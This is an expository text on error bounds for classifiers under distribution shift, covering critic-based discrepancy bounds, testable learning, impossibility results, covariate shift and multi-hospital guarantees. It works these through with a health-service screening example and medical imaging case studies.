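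Nobody knows the true rule on target patients, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, which they call a critic. When there are two labels, they train it to give each source patient the same label as the screening classifier h and each target patient the opposite label. They repeat the training from several starting points, keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data, and add that discrepancy to the source error. If the critic disagrees with h on 1% of source patients and 4% of target patients, the discrepancy is 3 percentage points. Adding it to the source error of 5% gives an estimated bound of 8%, before allowing for sampling error.

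The bound requires the critic's discrepancy to be at least as large as the true rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because training makes the critic as unfavourable to h as possible, whereas the true rule is not chosen to make h fail. Their critics are linear in a network's internal features, and they cite evidence that linear rules on such features can be accurate even after large shifts. But apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. Its advantage is that whether a simple critic could plausibly have as large a discrepancy as the true rule is easier to judge than a bare claim that the error will rise by at most 3 points.

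In one of their illustrations, a linear classifier separates squares from circles on the source. Another linear rule separates all source points from all target points, so the HΔH-divergence takes its maximum value and the bound based on it is useless. The worst linear critic has a discrepancy of only about 50 percentage points, because a straight line that agrees with the classifier on the source cannot disagree with it on every target point. If the true boundary bent sharply enough to reverse every target label, the classifier's target error would be 100% and the critic's bound would be wrong.

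The measured discrepancy can be too small because the class of critics is too limited or because training fails to find the critic in that class with the largest discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) concerns the second problem. Developers cannot train directly on a count of disagreements, so they use a smoother loss instead. A loss is Bayes-inconsistent if even perfect training on unlimited data may not produce the critic with the largest discrepancy. If it doesn't, the service would add too small a number to the source error.

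### The cost of sampling

Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem adds a margin for sampling error. With n_S source and n_T target inputs, none of them used to train the critic, the margin at confidence 1 − δ is

√((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)).

For 2,000 inputs from each group and 95% confidence, the sampling margin is √(10,000 × 3.0 / 8,000,000) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. The screening classifier's bound is then 5% + 3 + 6.1 = 14.1%, which is over the 10% limit. The sampling margin alone exceeds the 5 points available. To reduce it to 2 points and bring the bound to 10%, the service would need about 19,000 inputs from each group.

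Extra source inputs help more than extra target inputs when the two samples start out equal. The margin is 3.9 points with 8,000 source and 2,000 target inputs, and 5.6 points with the numbers reversed. Source inputs help more because the calculation uses them twice, once to count the classifier's mistakes and once to count its disagreements with the critic. Only the source inputs need labels.

### How tight and how reliable the bounds were

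Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides, with several ways of training the classifier. They measured how far the estimates were from the true target error, and their coverage, the share of shifts for which the true error did not exceed the estimate. With critics that used all of a network's features, the bound held for every shift but was on average 28 points away from the true error. With critics that used only the network's final scores, called logits, the average distance fell to 15 points and coverage to 98.9%. Leaving out the sampling margin reduced the distance to 8 points and coverage to 75.6%.

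Earlier methods aimed for accurate estimates, without a safety margin. Garg and colleagues' method counts how many target predictions exceed a confidence threshold chosen on source data. Its estimates were off by only 6.7 points on average, but they were at least as high as the true error for only 30% of shifts. The estimates also tended to be furthest off when the target error was high. Rosenfeld and Garg's method is much safer for a health service, but a bound that is typically 15 points too high would lead the service to reject almost any classifier with 5% source error.

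The critic's bound is less reliable for networks trained to hide the difference between groups, for which coverage with logits was only 75%. Domain-adversarial training penalises features from which a discriminator can tell source from target. Any critic with a large discrepancy provides such a discriminator, which predicts "target" whenever the critic and the classifier disagree. A discrepancy of 20 points would give a discriminator with 60% accuracy. The training therefore reduces the discrepancy that a critic can reach, whether or not the classifier improves on target patients.

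### Groups that overlap

Mishra and Liu (2025) found in *ODD* that the critic's training goals conflict when some source and target patients look alike. The critic is trained to agree with the classifier on source patients and disagree with it on target patients, but it has to give patients who look alike the same label. In their simulations, this made the critic more pessimistic than necessary, and it began to disagree with the classifier even on source patients.

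The overlap-aware version first trains a discriminator to estimate the probability that each patient came from the target. The disagreement part of the training loss weights each target patient by this probability, so patients who could easily have come from the source count less. The bound then also assumes that, where both groups have plenty of patients, the classifier's mistakes add no more to its target error than to its source error.

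Covariate shift can break this assumption. In the cut-off example, the mistakes between 0.5 and 0.6 account for 5% of source inputs but 10% of target inputs. Every target input lies in the region of overlap, so the theorem's discrepancy term is zero and the supposed bound is 5%, half the true error. The weights that Mishra and Liu use in practice reduce this problem, since a target input in the overlap would still keep about two thirds of its weight.

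They repeated most of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments and added a dataset of online comments. The table gives their results, including the sampling margin where the method has one. The first two columns of numbers are for networks without domain-adversarial training.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Coverage | Coverage, domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% | 20% |
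| Critic, all features | 28.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic, logits | 15.3 points | 99% | 75% |
| Overlap-aware critic, all features | 25.4 points | 99% | 93% |
| Overlap-aware critic, logits | 11.9 points | 93% | 73% |

With logits, the overlap-aware critic's bound is 3.4 points closer to the true error, but it fails for about 7% of shifts instead of 1%. Both methods allow for a 1% chance of failure from sampling, so the extra failures probably come from the assumptions. When the overlap-aware bound fails, it is too low by an average of 2.9 points, more than half of the health service's margin.

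Mishra and Liu also put λ back into the general form of the critic's bound, because the true rule may differ between groups, but they had to set it to zero to compute anything. The health service therefore can't learn from either set of experiments what would happen if the same record implied a different diagnosis for its patients than for the source's.

### Certifying the classifier or rejecting the data

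A critic that finds little disagreement leaves open the possibility that a better critic would find more. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for algorithms that can rule this out, and allowed them to give up when they cannot. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

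- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most a chosen ε.
- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by always rejecting. A rejection means only that the algorithm could not certify the classifier, which may still do well on the target.

The soundness condition above assumes that one rule in the class labels both groups without mistakes, so λ is zero. This excludes noisy labels and any change in the label rule. When λ is above zero, Klivans and colleagues relax the condition to allow an error of up to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee a low error if λ is 30 points. The algorithms assume that source inputs follow a known and convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but they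 assume nothing about target inputs.

#### Why not test the discrepancy itself

One could satisfy both conditions by estimating the HΔH-divergence and accepting if it is small. The amount of data needed is manageable, since it depends on the VC dimension, but the computation is not. To certify that the divergence is small, an algorithm must show that no pair of classifiers changes its disagreement rate by much, and there can be an enormous number of pairs. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that computing the divergence is hard in general. Testing whether it is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, according to Stavropoulos's poster *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most computer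 scientists believe none exists.

Testing whether the two input distributions are identical is no easier, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

#### What the algorithms check instead

Klivans and colleagues avoid both problems by checking simpler properties that guarantee a low error. One method uses the source labels to narrow down the true rule. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off, and source patients show that it lies between 0.50 and 0.52. Any two cut-offs in that range can disagree only on patients whose readings also fall in the range. If 3% of target patients have such readings, every cut-off in the range has a target error of at most 3%. If 40% do, the algorithm rejects. In the earlier example, this method would exclude the cut-off at 0 that produced the 35% bound, because that cut-off contradicts the source labels.

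With many variables, the range of possible rules becomes a region around the decision boundary. The method can fail if almost all source patients have the same label, because the source data then give little information about where the rare patients with the other label are. For such rules, the algorithm checks that these patients are also rare in the target. Suppose the source inputs are standard Gaussian and the rule refers only patients who are at least 10 standard deviations from the mean in some unknown direction. If the target inputs have the same variances and correlations as the source inputs, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such patients in the target to 1/10² = 1%, whatever the direction. A classifier that refers nobody then has a target error of at most 1%.

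A more general method, moment matching, compares averages of products of the variables. If these averages are nearly the same in both groups for all products up to some degree, then so is the average of any polynomial of that degree with moderate coefficients. Many classifiers lie between two polynomials that are close together on the source. If the averages match, those polynomials are also close together on the target, so a polynomial fitted to the source labels remains accurate there. The number of averages to compare rises quickly with the degree. For 20 variables, there are 230 up to degree 2, about 10,600 up to degree 4 and about 30 million up to degree 10.

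Certifying a classifier can take much longer than training one. When the true rule marks a convex set, a region without dents or holes, known methods can learn it from Gaussian data in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is the number of variables. Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting both of their conditions needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0.

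#### Testing a finished classifier

The health service already has a classifier, so it would prefer a test that it can run separately from training. Chandrasekaran and colleagues provide such tests, which compare the given classifier only with a neighbourhood of rules that must contain the true one. A smaller neighbourhood makes the test easier but requires more accurate training. For regions bounded by several linear rules, training on Gaussian data can locate the boundary closely enough that the test only has to check whether too many target patients are near it. This takes polynomial time. But the service has to trust the developers' claim about training, because it cannot use its own unlabelled records to confirm that the true rule is in the neighbourhood.

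Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and inputs from two real hospitals never quite do. The first algorithms could reject after detecting even a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must also accept moderate shifts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give tests that accept any target distribution that is not too spread out and not too concentrated near a boundary, even if it is far from the source.

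*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers instead of labels. Its error guarantee depends on λ and on the lowest source error of any network in the class.

### Removing the source error from the bound

This guarantee, like the usual one for classifiers, is weak when labels are noisy. If the two groups are identical and the best rule has 4% error, λ is 8%, and adding the lowest source error of 4% gives a guarantee of 12%. An ordinary learning guarantee for the same data would be close to 4%.

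Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduces the excess with a measure called shift multiaccuracy error. For a classifier h, it is the largest value of

(share of target patients on whom h and f disagree) − (source error of f)

over all f in the class. It involves source labels and target inputs but no target labels. Taking f to be h*, the classifier with the lowest joint error, shows that

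target error ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ.

The first term is never larger than the source error plus the one-classifier discrepancy, so this bound is at least as good as the earlier one for any finished classifier. It is better when developers train the classifier to make the first term small. Stavropoulos shows that the source error can then disappear from the bound, which leaves λ, a small training error and the discrepancy.

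A predictor with a lower bound can still have a higher error. Suppose every patient in both groups has the same record, 4% are sick, and the class contains only the rules "everyone is healthy" and "everyone is sick". The first rule has 4% error, so its bound is 4% + 8% = 12%, and the health service would have to reject it. A predictor that calls a random 4% of patients sick disagrees with each rule exactly as often as the true labels do, so its shift multiaccuracy error is zero and its bound is 8%, within the service's limit. But its error is 7.7%, nearly twice the first rule's.

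## What can be guaranteed without labels from the target group

Every bound so far that works with unlabelled target records also requires an assumption about the target's labels or includes a term, such as λ, that depends on them. This is unavoidable because two target groups can have identical records but different labels.

### Two possible target groups

Suppose 30% of the health service's patients have borderline records, and nobody knows whether these patients are healthy or sick. Consider two possible target groups, one where the borderline patients are all healthy and one where they are all sick. The records and the labels of the other 70% are the same in both. Whichever label a classifier gives a borderline patient, it is wrong in one of the two groups. Its error rates on the two groups add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or more. More unlabelled records would not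 help, because they would look the same in both groups.

Now suppose the source also has the same records, and its borderline patients are healthy. The transport distance and the HΔH-divergence between the source and either target are both zero. The screening classifier has 5% error if the target's borderline patients are healthy, but between 25% and 35% if they are sick. The disagreement bound still holds in the second case, because λ is then at least 30% and the bound is at least 35%. But we can't tell from the records which value of λ applies.

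Garg and colleagues show that source data and target inputs do not determine target accuracy, a result that rests on the same ambiguity. If the records have the same distribution in both groups, a 5% source error guarantees at most 10% target error only if the two groups' labels differ on at most 5% of records. In the example, the service would have to defend that 5% limit, which is a claim about medicine and about how clinicians assign labels.

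### Which assumptions are enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used pairs of possible targets to test three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence, and a small joint error λ. They asked whether an algorithm given as many labelled source cases and unlabelled target records as it needs can bring its target error close to the lowest in the class. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough, by the bound in the previous section. If covariate shift holds but only one of the other two assumptions does, no algorithm can guarantee this.

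In this example, adapted from theirs, covariate shift holds and the divergence is small. Readings are whole numbers from 1 to 100. Source patients have odd readings and target patients have even ones, each equally common within its group. All source patients are healthy, while the target patients are either all healthy or all sick. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no reading occurs in both groups, so none can have a different label probability in each. The classifiers are cut-off rules that refer everyone at or above some reading. Two rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even readings, so ½d is only 2 points. Yet every classifier's error rates on the two possible targets add up to 100%.

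Another of their constructions has covariate shift and a small λ. Source readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Source patients are healthy below 0.97, sick from 0.97 to 0.99, and healthy above 0.99. All target patients have readings above 0.99, but never the same reading as a source patient, and again they are either all healthy or all sick. If they are healthy, the rule "refer nobody" classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies 2% of source patients. If they are sick, a cut-off at 0.97 classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies 1% of source patients. So λ is at most 2% in either case, but the service still doesn't know which rule to use.

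A short calculation explains why the remaining pair of assumptions works. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the joint errors for the two possible targets. In each case, some rule does well on both the source and that target. These two rules can disagree on few source patients, since both are accurate there, and on at most ½d more target patients. The labels of the two possible targets can therefore differ on a share of patients no larger than

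λ₁ + λ₂ + ½d.

| Example | λ if target healthy | λ if target sick | ½d | Share on which labels can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even readings | 0% | 98% | 2 points | 100% |
| Target readings above 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 99 points | 100% |
| Small λ and small divergence | 1% | 1% | 3 points | 5% |

In the last row, the ambiguity forces an error of at most 2.5%.

The second example also shows that reweighting, which gives more weight to source cases that resemble target records, can raise the target error. Ordinary training on the source chooses the cut-off at 0.97. Reweighting puts most of the weight on the source patients above 0.99, who are healthy, and so leads to "refer nobody". With the same training data, this change lowers the target error from 100% to zero if the target patients are healthy, and raises it from zero to 100% if they are sick.

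Covariate shift alone does not exclude these examples, although they are artificial, since no disease depends on whether a reading is odd. A Lipschitz condition would exclude them. If the probability of disease changed by at most 0.02 per unit of reading, target patients whose readings were one unit from a reading with no risk would have at most a 2% risk. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in realistic problems the same input rarely occurs in both samples. When none does, covariate shift places no restriction on the labels in those samples unless a further assumption connects the labels of similar inputs.

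### Making the groups look alike

Because a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, developers often use domain-adversarial training to give the two groups similar features. A network that turned every record into the same number would match the groups perfectly, but developers could detect the problem from its high source error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) shows that target error can still be very high even when the features match and source error is low.

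In their counterexample, source readings are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target readings between 1 and 2. Patients with readings between −0.5 and 1.5 are sick and the rest are healthy, so a rule that refers exactly the patients in that interval makes no errors on either group, and λ is zero. Suppose the network adds 1 to negative readings and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Both groups are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart, but the sick patients are in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. At every value of the new feature, any rule based on it classifies one group correctly and the other incorrectly. Its error rates on the two groups therefore add up to 100%, so a classifier with 5% source error has 95% target error.

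Training has raised λ from zero to 100%. The network could have avoided this by replacing each positive reading x with 2 − x, which would have matched the groups just as well and put the sick patients in the upper half of both. Unlabelled target records give no reason to prefer one transformation over the other.

In this example, half of the patients in each group are sick. When the class frequencies differ, matching the feature distributions perfectly forces errors whatever transformation the network learns, because any classifier based on those features refers the same share of patients in both groups. Suppose 10% of source patients and 26% of target patients are sick. The error in each group is at least the difference between the share referred and the share who are sick, so the two errors add up to at least 16%. A classifier with 5% source error then has at least 11% target error, which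 is over the health service's limit, even though a rule based on the original records might have been right about everyone.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which also covers imperfect matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)².

D_labels and D_features are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two groups' label distributions and between their feature distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features, but it can be far too low. For class frequencies of 10% and 26% and perfectly matched features, it is 1.6%, a tenth of the value from comparing referral rates. In the counterexample it is zero, as Zhao and colleagues note, because the class frequencies are equal.

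They also trained domain-adversarial networks on three sets of digit images with different digit frequencies. In all four source-target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. One would expect this decline from the theory, although prolonged training could also have lowered target accuracy for other reasons. A developer without target labels could not see when the decline began.

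Zhao and colleagues' upper bound replaces λ with the share of patients on whom the two groups' label rules disagree, measured on whichever group gives the smaller value. This term is zero under covariate shift, when the same record has the same meaning in both groups. That is not enough to make matching the features safe, because the features that the classifier uses must also have the same meaning in both groups. In the counterexample, one rule labels all the original readings correctly, but the same feature value means "sick" in one group and "healthy" in the other.

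### When the labels follow one rule

A health service might argue that the same disease produces the same signs everywhere, so one rule should label both groups. If a given record does have the same label probabilities in both groups, an assumption called covariate shift, then the target's label probabilities are unknown only for records that the source lacks. When the source covers every kind of target record, the source and the unlabeled target records together determine the classifier's target error.

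To calculate that error, the service weights each source case by how many times as common its kind of record is in the target, then averages the weighted losses. If a kind of record makes up 2% of the source and 10% of the target, each case of that kind counts five times. The estimate is noisier than an ordinary average because it depends heavily on a few cases. In a test set of 10,000, about 200 such cases would represent a tenth of the target.

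The error bound needs a separate allowance for target patients whose records never occur in the source. Suppose they make up 3% of the target, and mistakes on the remaining patients amount to 4% of the target. The target error is then at most 7%, even if the classifier is wrong about every patient in the 3%. If they made up 12% of the target, no classifier could guarantee an error below 6% without a further assumption, because their labels could be all positive or all negative, and any classifier would be wrong about at least half of them in one of those cases.

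Even when the source population covers the target population, samples from the two may have no records in common. Suppose every record determines its label, half of the source patients are sick, and the target patients are either all sick or all healthy. To find out which, the service needs a target record that also appears in the source sample. If there are a million equally common source records and the target patients are spread evenly over half of them, the service can expect 0.01 matches from 100 cases in each group and one match from 1,000 in each. With a trillion possible records, it would need about a million cases from each group to expect one match.

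Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the groups are related and even when a small class contains a perfect rule for the target. In some settings, most of those cases can be unlabelled target records, and the number of labelled source cases stays at the level that ordinary learning requires.

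Covariate shift can fail when a variable that affects the disease is missing from the record. Suppose that, among patients with a certain record, 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers are sick at both hospitals, but neither hospital records smoking. If 20% of these patients smoke at the source hospital and 80% smoke at the target, then 20% are sick at the source and 50% at the target. A classifier that calls them all healthy is therefore wrong for 20% of them at the source and 50% at the target. Collecting more of the same records would not fix this, but adding smoking to the record would restore covariate shift, because smokers have the same disease rate at both hospitals, as do non-smokers.

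Redko and colleagues list five theoretical results on the difficulty of learning without target labels, and covariate shift is among the assumptions considered in all five. Assuming covariate shift can be useful, but the service still has to show that the source population covers its patients and that the record contains the relevant information.

### Reaching records that the source lacks

Other assumptions can make up for a lack of coverage. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the source is missing an entire subgroup. For example, the source hospital might have records for sick and healthy younger patients but only healthy older ones. The paper assumes that patients with the same label and background (here, age band) have the same distribution of records at the source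 and target hospitals.

We can then use the source to learn how records are distributed among healthy older patients, and any older target patients that this distribution does not account for must be sick. Suppose 2% of healthy older patients at the source have a certain kind of record, as do 4% of all older patients at the target. If 80% of older target patients are healthy, then healthy patients with this record make up 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% of all older target patients. So 1.6% / 4% = 40% of older target patients with this record are healthy, and 60% are sick. The 80% is unknown in practice, but Ying and colleagues estimate such proportions by matching the distributions of the observed data.

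The method depends on healthy older patients looking the same at both hospitals. If the target hospital used different monitors, the subtraction could count the change in readings as disease. Ying and colleagues warn that adversarial feature matching can align the subgroup missing from the source with one that the source contains.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that some feature connects the two groups, although the learner does not know which one. They adapt the idea from invariant risk minimisation, a training approach that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every group. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a known set of feature maps and assume that at least one of them has these properties:

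- It keeps all the information needed for the lowest possible source error, and it leaves a margin between source cases with different best labels.
- It places every target case well within half that margin of some source case.
- If it places a source case and a target case within half the margin of each other, they have the same best label.

With such a map, one can label each target patient by a vote among the nearest source patients in the feature space. As the source sample grows, the target error approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve. This holds even when the two groups' original records do not overlap at all and the divergence between them is as large as possible.

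The remaining difficulty is finding the right map. Suppose the two candidate features are the lesion and the scanner mark from the earlier example. If the mark does not predict disease at the source, labelled source data are enough to reject it. If it does predict disease there, but the target's scanners leave marks of a brightness that never occurs at the source, unlabelled target images are enough to reject it, because the mark does not place target cases near source cases. If both features predict the source labels perfectly and take the same values at both hospitals, neither kind of data can show which one to use. If the two features then disagree on half of the target patients, every classifier has at least 25% error either when the lesion determines the target labels or when the mark does, so the service needs some target labels.

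Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient in their setting. Source data are enough only if every map that preserves source accuracy also has the other two properties. With unlabelled target data, it is enough that every map with the first two properties also has the third.

This theory is more hopeful than one based on divergence, because large differences in irrelevant features do no harm. But the third property concerns target labels, so the health service must defend it on medical grounds. The preprint's guarantees also apply only in the limit of large samples, so they do not give an error bound for, say, 10,000 source patients.

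### Matching the worst rule that fits every source

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) makes no assumption about how the target relates to the sources. Its motivating example is a rural population with little data of its own, for which developers must rely on data from large hospitals. No useful error bound can hold for every possible target, so the paper offers a weaker guarantee.

They start with k source groups and assume that some rule in the class has an error of at most α on every one of them. They then choose a somewhat higher threshold β. The benchmark set contains every rule whose error is at most β on all k sources. The learner must produce a classifier that, for every target group, satisfies

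target error ≤ highest target error of any benchmark rule + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. With a single source and ε = 0, the right-hand side is the weak modulus of transfer, stated for error instead of excess error. Each additional source can only remove rules from the benchmark set, so it can lower the promised error but never raise it.

The guarantee is useful exactly when every rule that fits the sources also does well on the target. Suppose the scanner mark accompanies the lesion at all 50 source hospitals but appears at random at the target. The mark rule fits the sources, so it is in the benchmark set, but it has 50% target error. The guaranteed error bound is therefore at least 50%. Adding a 51st source hospital where the mark appears at random would remove the mark rule from the set.

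The service cannot calculate the promised limit without target labels. If it assumes that some benchmark rule has at most 2% error on its patients, it can use unlabelled records to estimate how often the benchmark rules disagree and so limit the error of the others. If no two benchmark rules disagree on more than 3% of those patients, every benchmark rule has at most 5% target error.

#### How many source cases the promise requires

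Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that the number of labelled source cases needed in the worst case is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² × k × (d + ln(1/δ)),

where d is the VC dimension of the class and 1 − δ is the confidence. For fixed error thresholds and confidence, this is of order kd. Linear rules on 99 measurements have d = 100. With α = 2%, β = 5%, 95% confidence and 50 hospitals, the formula gives about 290,000 cases, and with 500 hospitals about 2.9 million.

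The factor k arises because each source may be the only one that exposes certain bad rules. In the construction behind the lower bound, one rule has error α on every source. Every other rule has error α on all the sources but one, where its error is slightly above β. The learner has to test every source thoroughly to find the first rule, and it needs that rule because all the others have 50% error at the target, where the first makes no mistakes. Doing well on the k sources themselves takes far fewer cases, on the order of k + d. A learner can achieve that with a majority vote of several rules, but the vote may not belong to the benchmark set.

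They also define a relaxed benchmark set, which includes rules that exceed β on up to a share γ of the sources. This replaces the factor k in the formula with 1/γ. With γ = 10%, the service needs about 57,000 cases whether there are 50 hospitals or 500. For a fixed γ, the number of cases needed is of order d.

The saving is possible because a rule outside the relaxed set fails at more than a tenth of the hospitals, so a random selection of hospitals is likely to expose it. One of their algorithms works as follows:

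1. Choose a source at random and draw a small batch of labelled cases from it.
2. For each rule, record whether its error on the batch exceeds the midpoint between α and β.
3. Repeat many times and return the rule that exceeded the midpoint least often.

These results concern the amount of data, and going through every rule in a large class could take far too long.

The guarantee from the smaller sample is weaker because the relaxed set contains more rules. Suppose the mark rule fails at only one of 50 hospitals. The strict set excludes it, but the relaxed set with γ = 10% includes it because up to five failures are allowed. The guaranteed error is then at least 50% again. A service should choose the relaxed version only if it believes that rules which fail at a few hospitals would still work for its own patients, for instance because those hospitals had unusual data. Adding a small labelled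 sample from the target group does not reduce the number of source cases needed in the worst case.

### Source groups drawn at random

A definite error limit is possible if the source groups are a random sample from a larger collection of groups. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization*, ask how many groups a learner must see before its classifier stays within an error limit on most groups in the collection. They assume that a single classifier in the learner's class is within the limit by some margin on every group. With the health service's 10% limit and a margin of 5 points, that classifier must have less than 5% error at every hospital.

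The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. A set of hospitals is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some rule in the class has less than 5% error at each hospital in the first part and more than 10% at each hospital in the second. For two hospitals, this means the class contains a rule that works at both, one that works only at the first, one that works only at the second, and one that works at neither. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. When it is high, success at many hospitals can be weak evidence of success at the others.

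If the dimension is D and the learner sees n random groups, the share of groups on which its classifier exceeds the limit is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

(D + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With D = 10 and 95% confidence, about 260 hospitals are needed for the classifier to stay within the limit at 95% of hospitals. If the hospitals are so similar that D = 1, about 80 are enough. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger collection of groups and a stricter error limit. D is at most a constant times d × ln(1/margin), so any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned in this sense. With d = 100 and a margin of 5 points, the worst case is about 6,000 hospitals if the constant is 1.

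As in group DRO, the learner minimises the highest error over the observed hospitals instead of the average. Dwork, Hu and Shao give an example of how the average can be misleading. One rule has 30% error on every group, and another has no errors on half of the groups and 50% error on the rest. The second rule has the lower average, 25%, but exceeds a 30% limit on half of the groups.

Estimating every rule's error at each of k observed hospitals takes on the order of kd labelled cases. The relaxed benchmark reduces this to order d for fixed accuracy. However, the number of hospitals needed stays of the same order, and the share of hospitals over the limit can rise by γ.

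Even with this guarantee, a health service's own hospital could be among the 5% where the classifier exceeds the limit. And if the developers sampled only large urban hospitals, the 5% figure applies only to such hospitals, so a rural service would need a separate reason to think the guarantee covers its patients.

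## How the assumptions fail on real groups

A classifier often does worse at hospitals other than the one that built it. Dwork and colleagues, in their work on rural health services, call this the Harvard–Stanford problem, in which a classifier trained on Harvard's patients can have a higher error at Stanford than one trained there. Patients may differ in diet, environmental exposures and genes, and laboratories may use different methods or batches of chemicals when they collect specimens.

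A rise in error doesn't show which assumption failed. To find out, researchers have had to relabel test cases, read through individual mistakes or compare similar records from both groups.

### Subtypes hidden inside one label

The mixture formula requires the classifier's error on every group whose share changes, but the dataset may not have labels for those groups. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for such unrecorded subtypes.

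One case is a classifier that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its c-statistic was 0.994, and it missed 1.9% of the 643 fractures in the test set. Suppose a health service will accept a miss rate of at most 10%. For 643 fractures, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so the service could be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 6.7%, and the classifier would appear to be safe.

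A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The classifier missed 10% of the 38 subtle fractures and 8.9% of the 81 cervical ones (in the neck of the thigh bone). With so few subtle fractures, the margin is about 20 points, so their true miss rate could be as high as 30%. A hospital that sees mostly subtle fractures could not rely on the 6.7%.

A classifier can do worse on a common subtype than on a rare one. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", 11% of the abnormal cases contained metal hardware and 43% showed degenerative joint disease. The c-statistic was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for hardware, which is easy to see, and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Labelling errors may partly explain the low score, since only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor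 findings out of their reports.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of hidden stratification. Some subtypes are hard to classify because they resemble cases with a different label. Others are rare, so ordinary training gives them little weight. Group robust training can close a gap caused by rarity, but no training method can remove one caused by resemblance.

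A radiologist can label only the subtypes he or she thinks of, so researchers also search for subtypes automatically. Sohoni and colleagues cluster the cases within each label by the features that a trained network computes. If two subtypes with the same label had the same distribution of features, the network would have the same error rate on both. So if the error rates differ greatly, the feature distributions must differ too. On four image tasks, the gap between the worst cluster's performance and the worst subtype's was, on average, less than half the gap between overall performance and the worst subtype's. For example, if overall accuracy is 95% and the worst subtype's is 75%, the worst cluster's would be within 10 points of 75%.

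*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation in images, which makes clusters less likely to reveal that variation. Small differences in how a hospital acquires its images can also raise the error without triggering alarms based on distances between features. A health service that relied on a small transport distance would miss this problem if it had assumed too low a Lipschitz constant.

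*Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that clinically important failures don't always follow the most readily available metadata, so comparing errors across the groups that a hospital already records isn't enough.

### A guarantee that held only on average

Monitors in intensive care raise an alarm when they detect ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, trained a classifier to help decide which of these alarms to silence. They used 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, and experts had judged 71% of these alarms false. They wanted to be 95% confident that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine.

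The classifier estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine, and the system silences alarms below a threshold. For each of 59 possible thresholds, Syed and Yasaei used labelled alarms kept out of training to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. They accepted a threshold only if this limit was at most 5%. Because they tried 59 thresholds, each had to pass at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/59, or about 99.9%.

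Overall, fewer than 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. But about 6% of the recordings had no usable pulse signal, and 16 of the 213 silenced alarms from these recordings were genuine (7.5%). That is 2.6 times the rate when all the signals were present, which was 180 of 6,133 (2.9%). If another hospital had the same two rates, more than 5% of its silenced alarms would be genuine once more than 45% of them came from recordings without a pulse signal. In the study, about 3% did.

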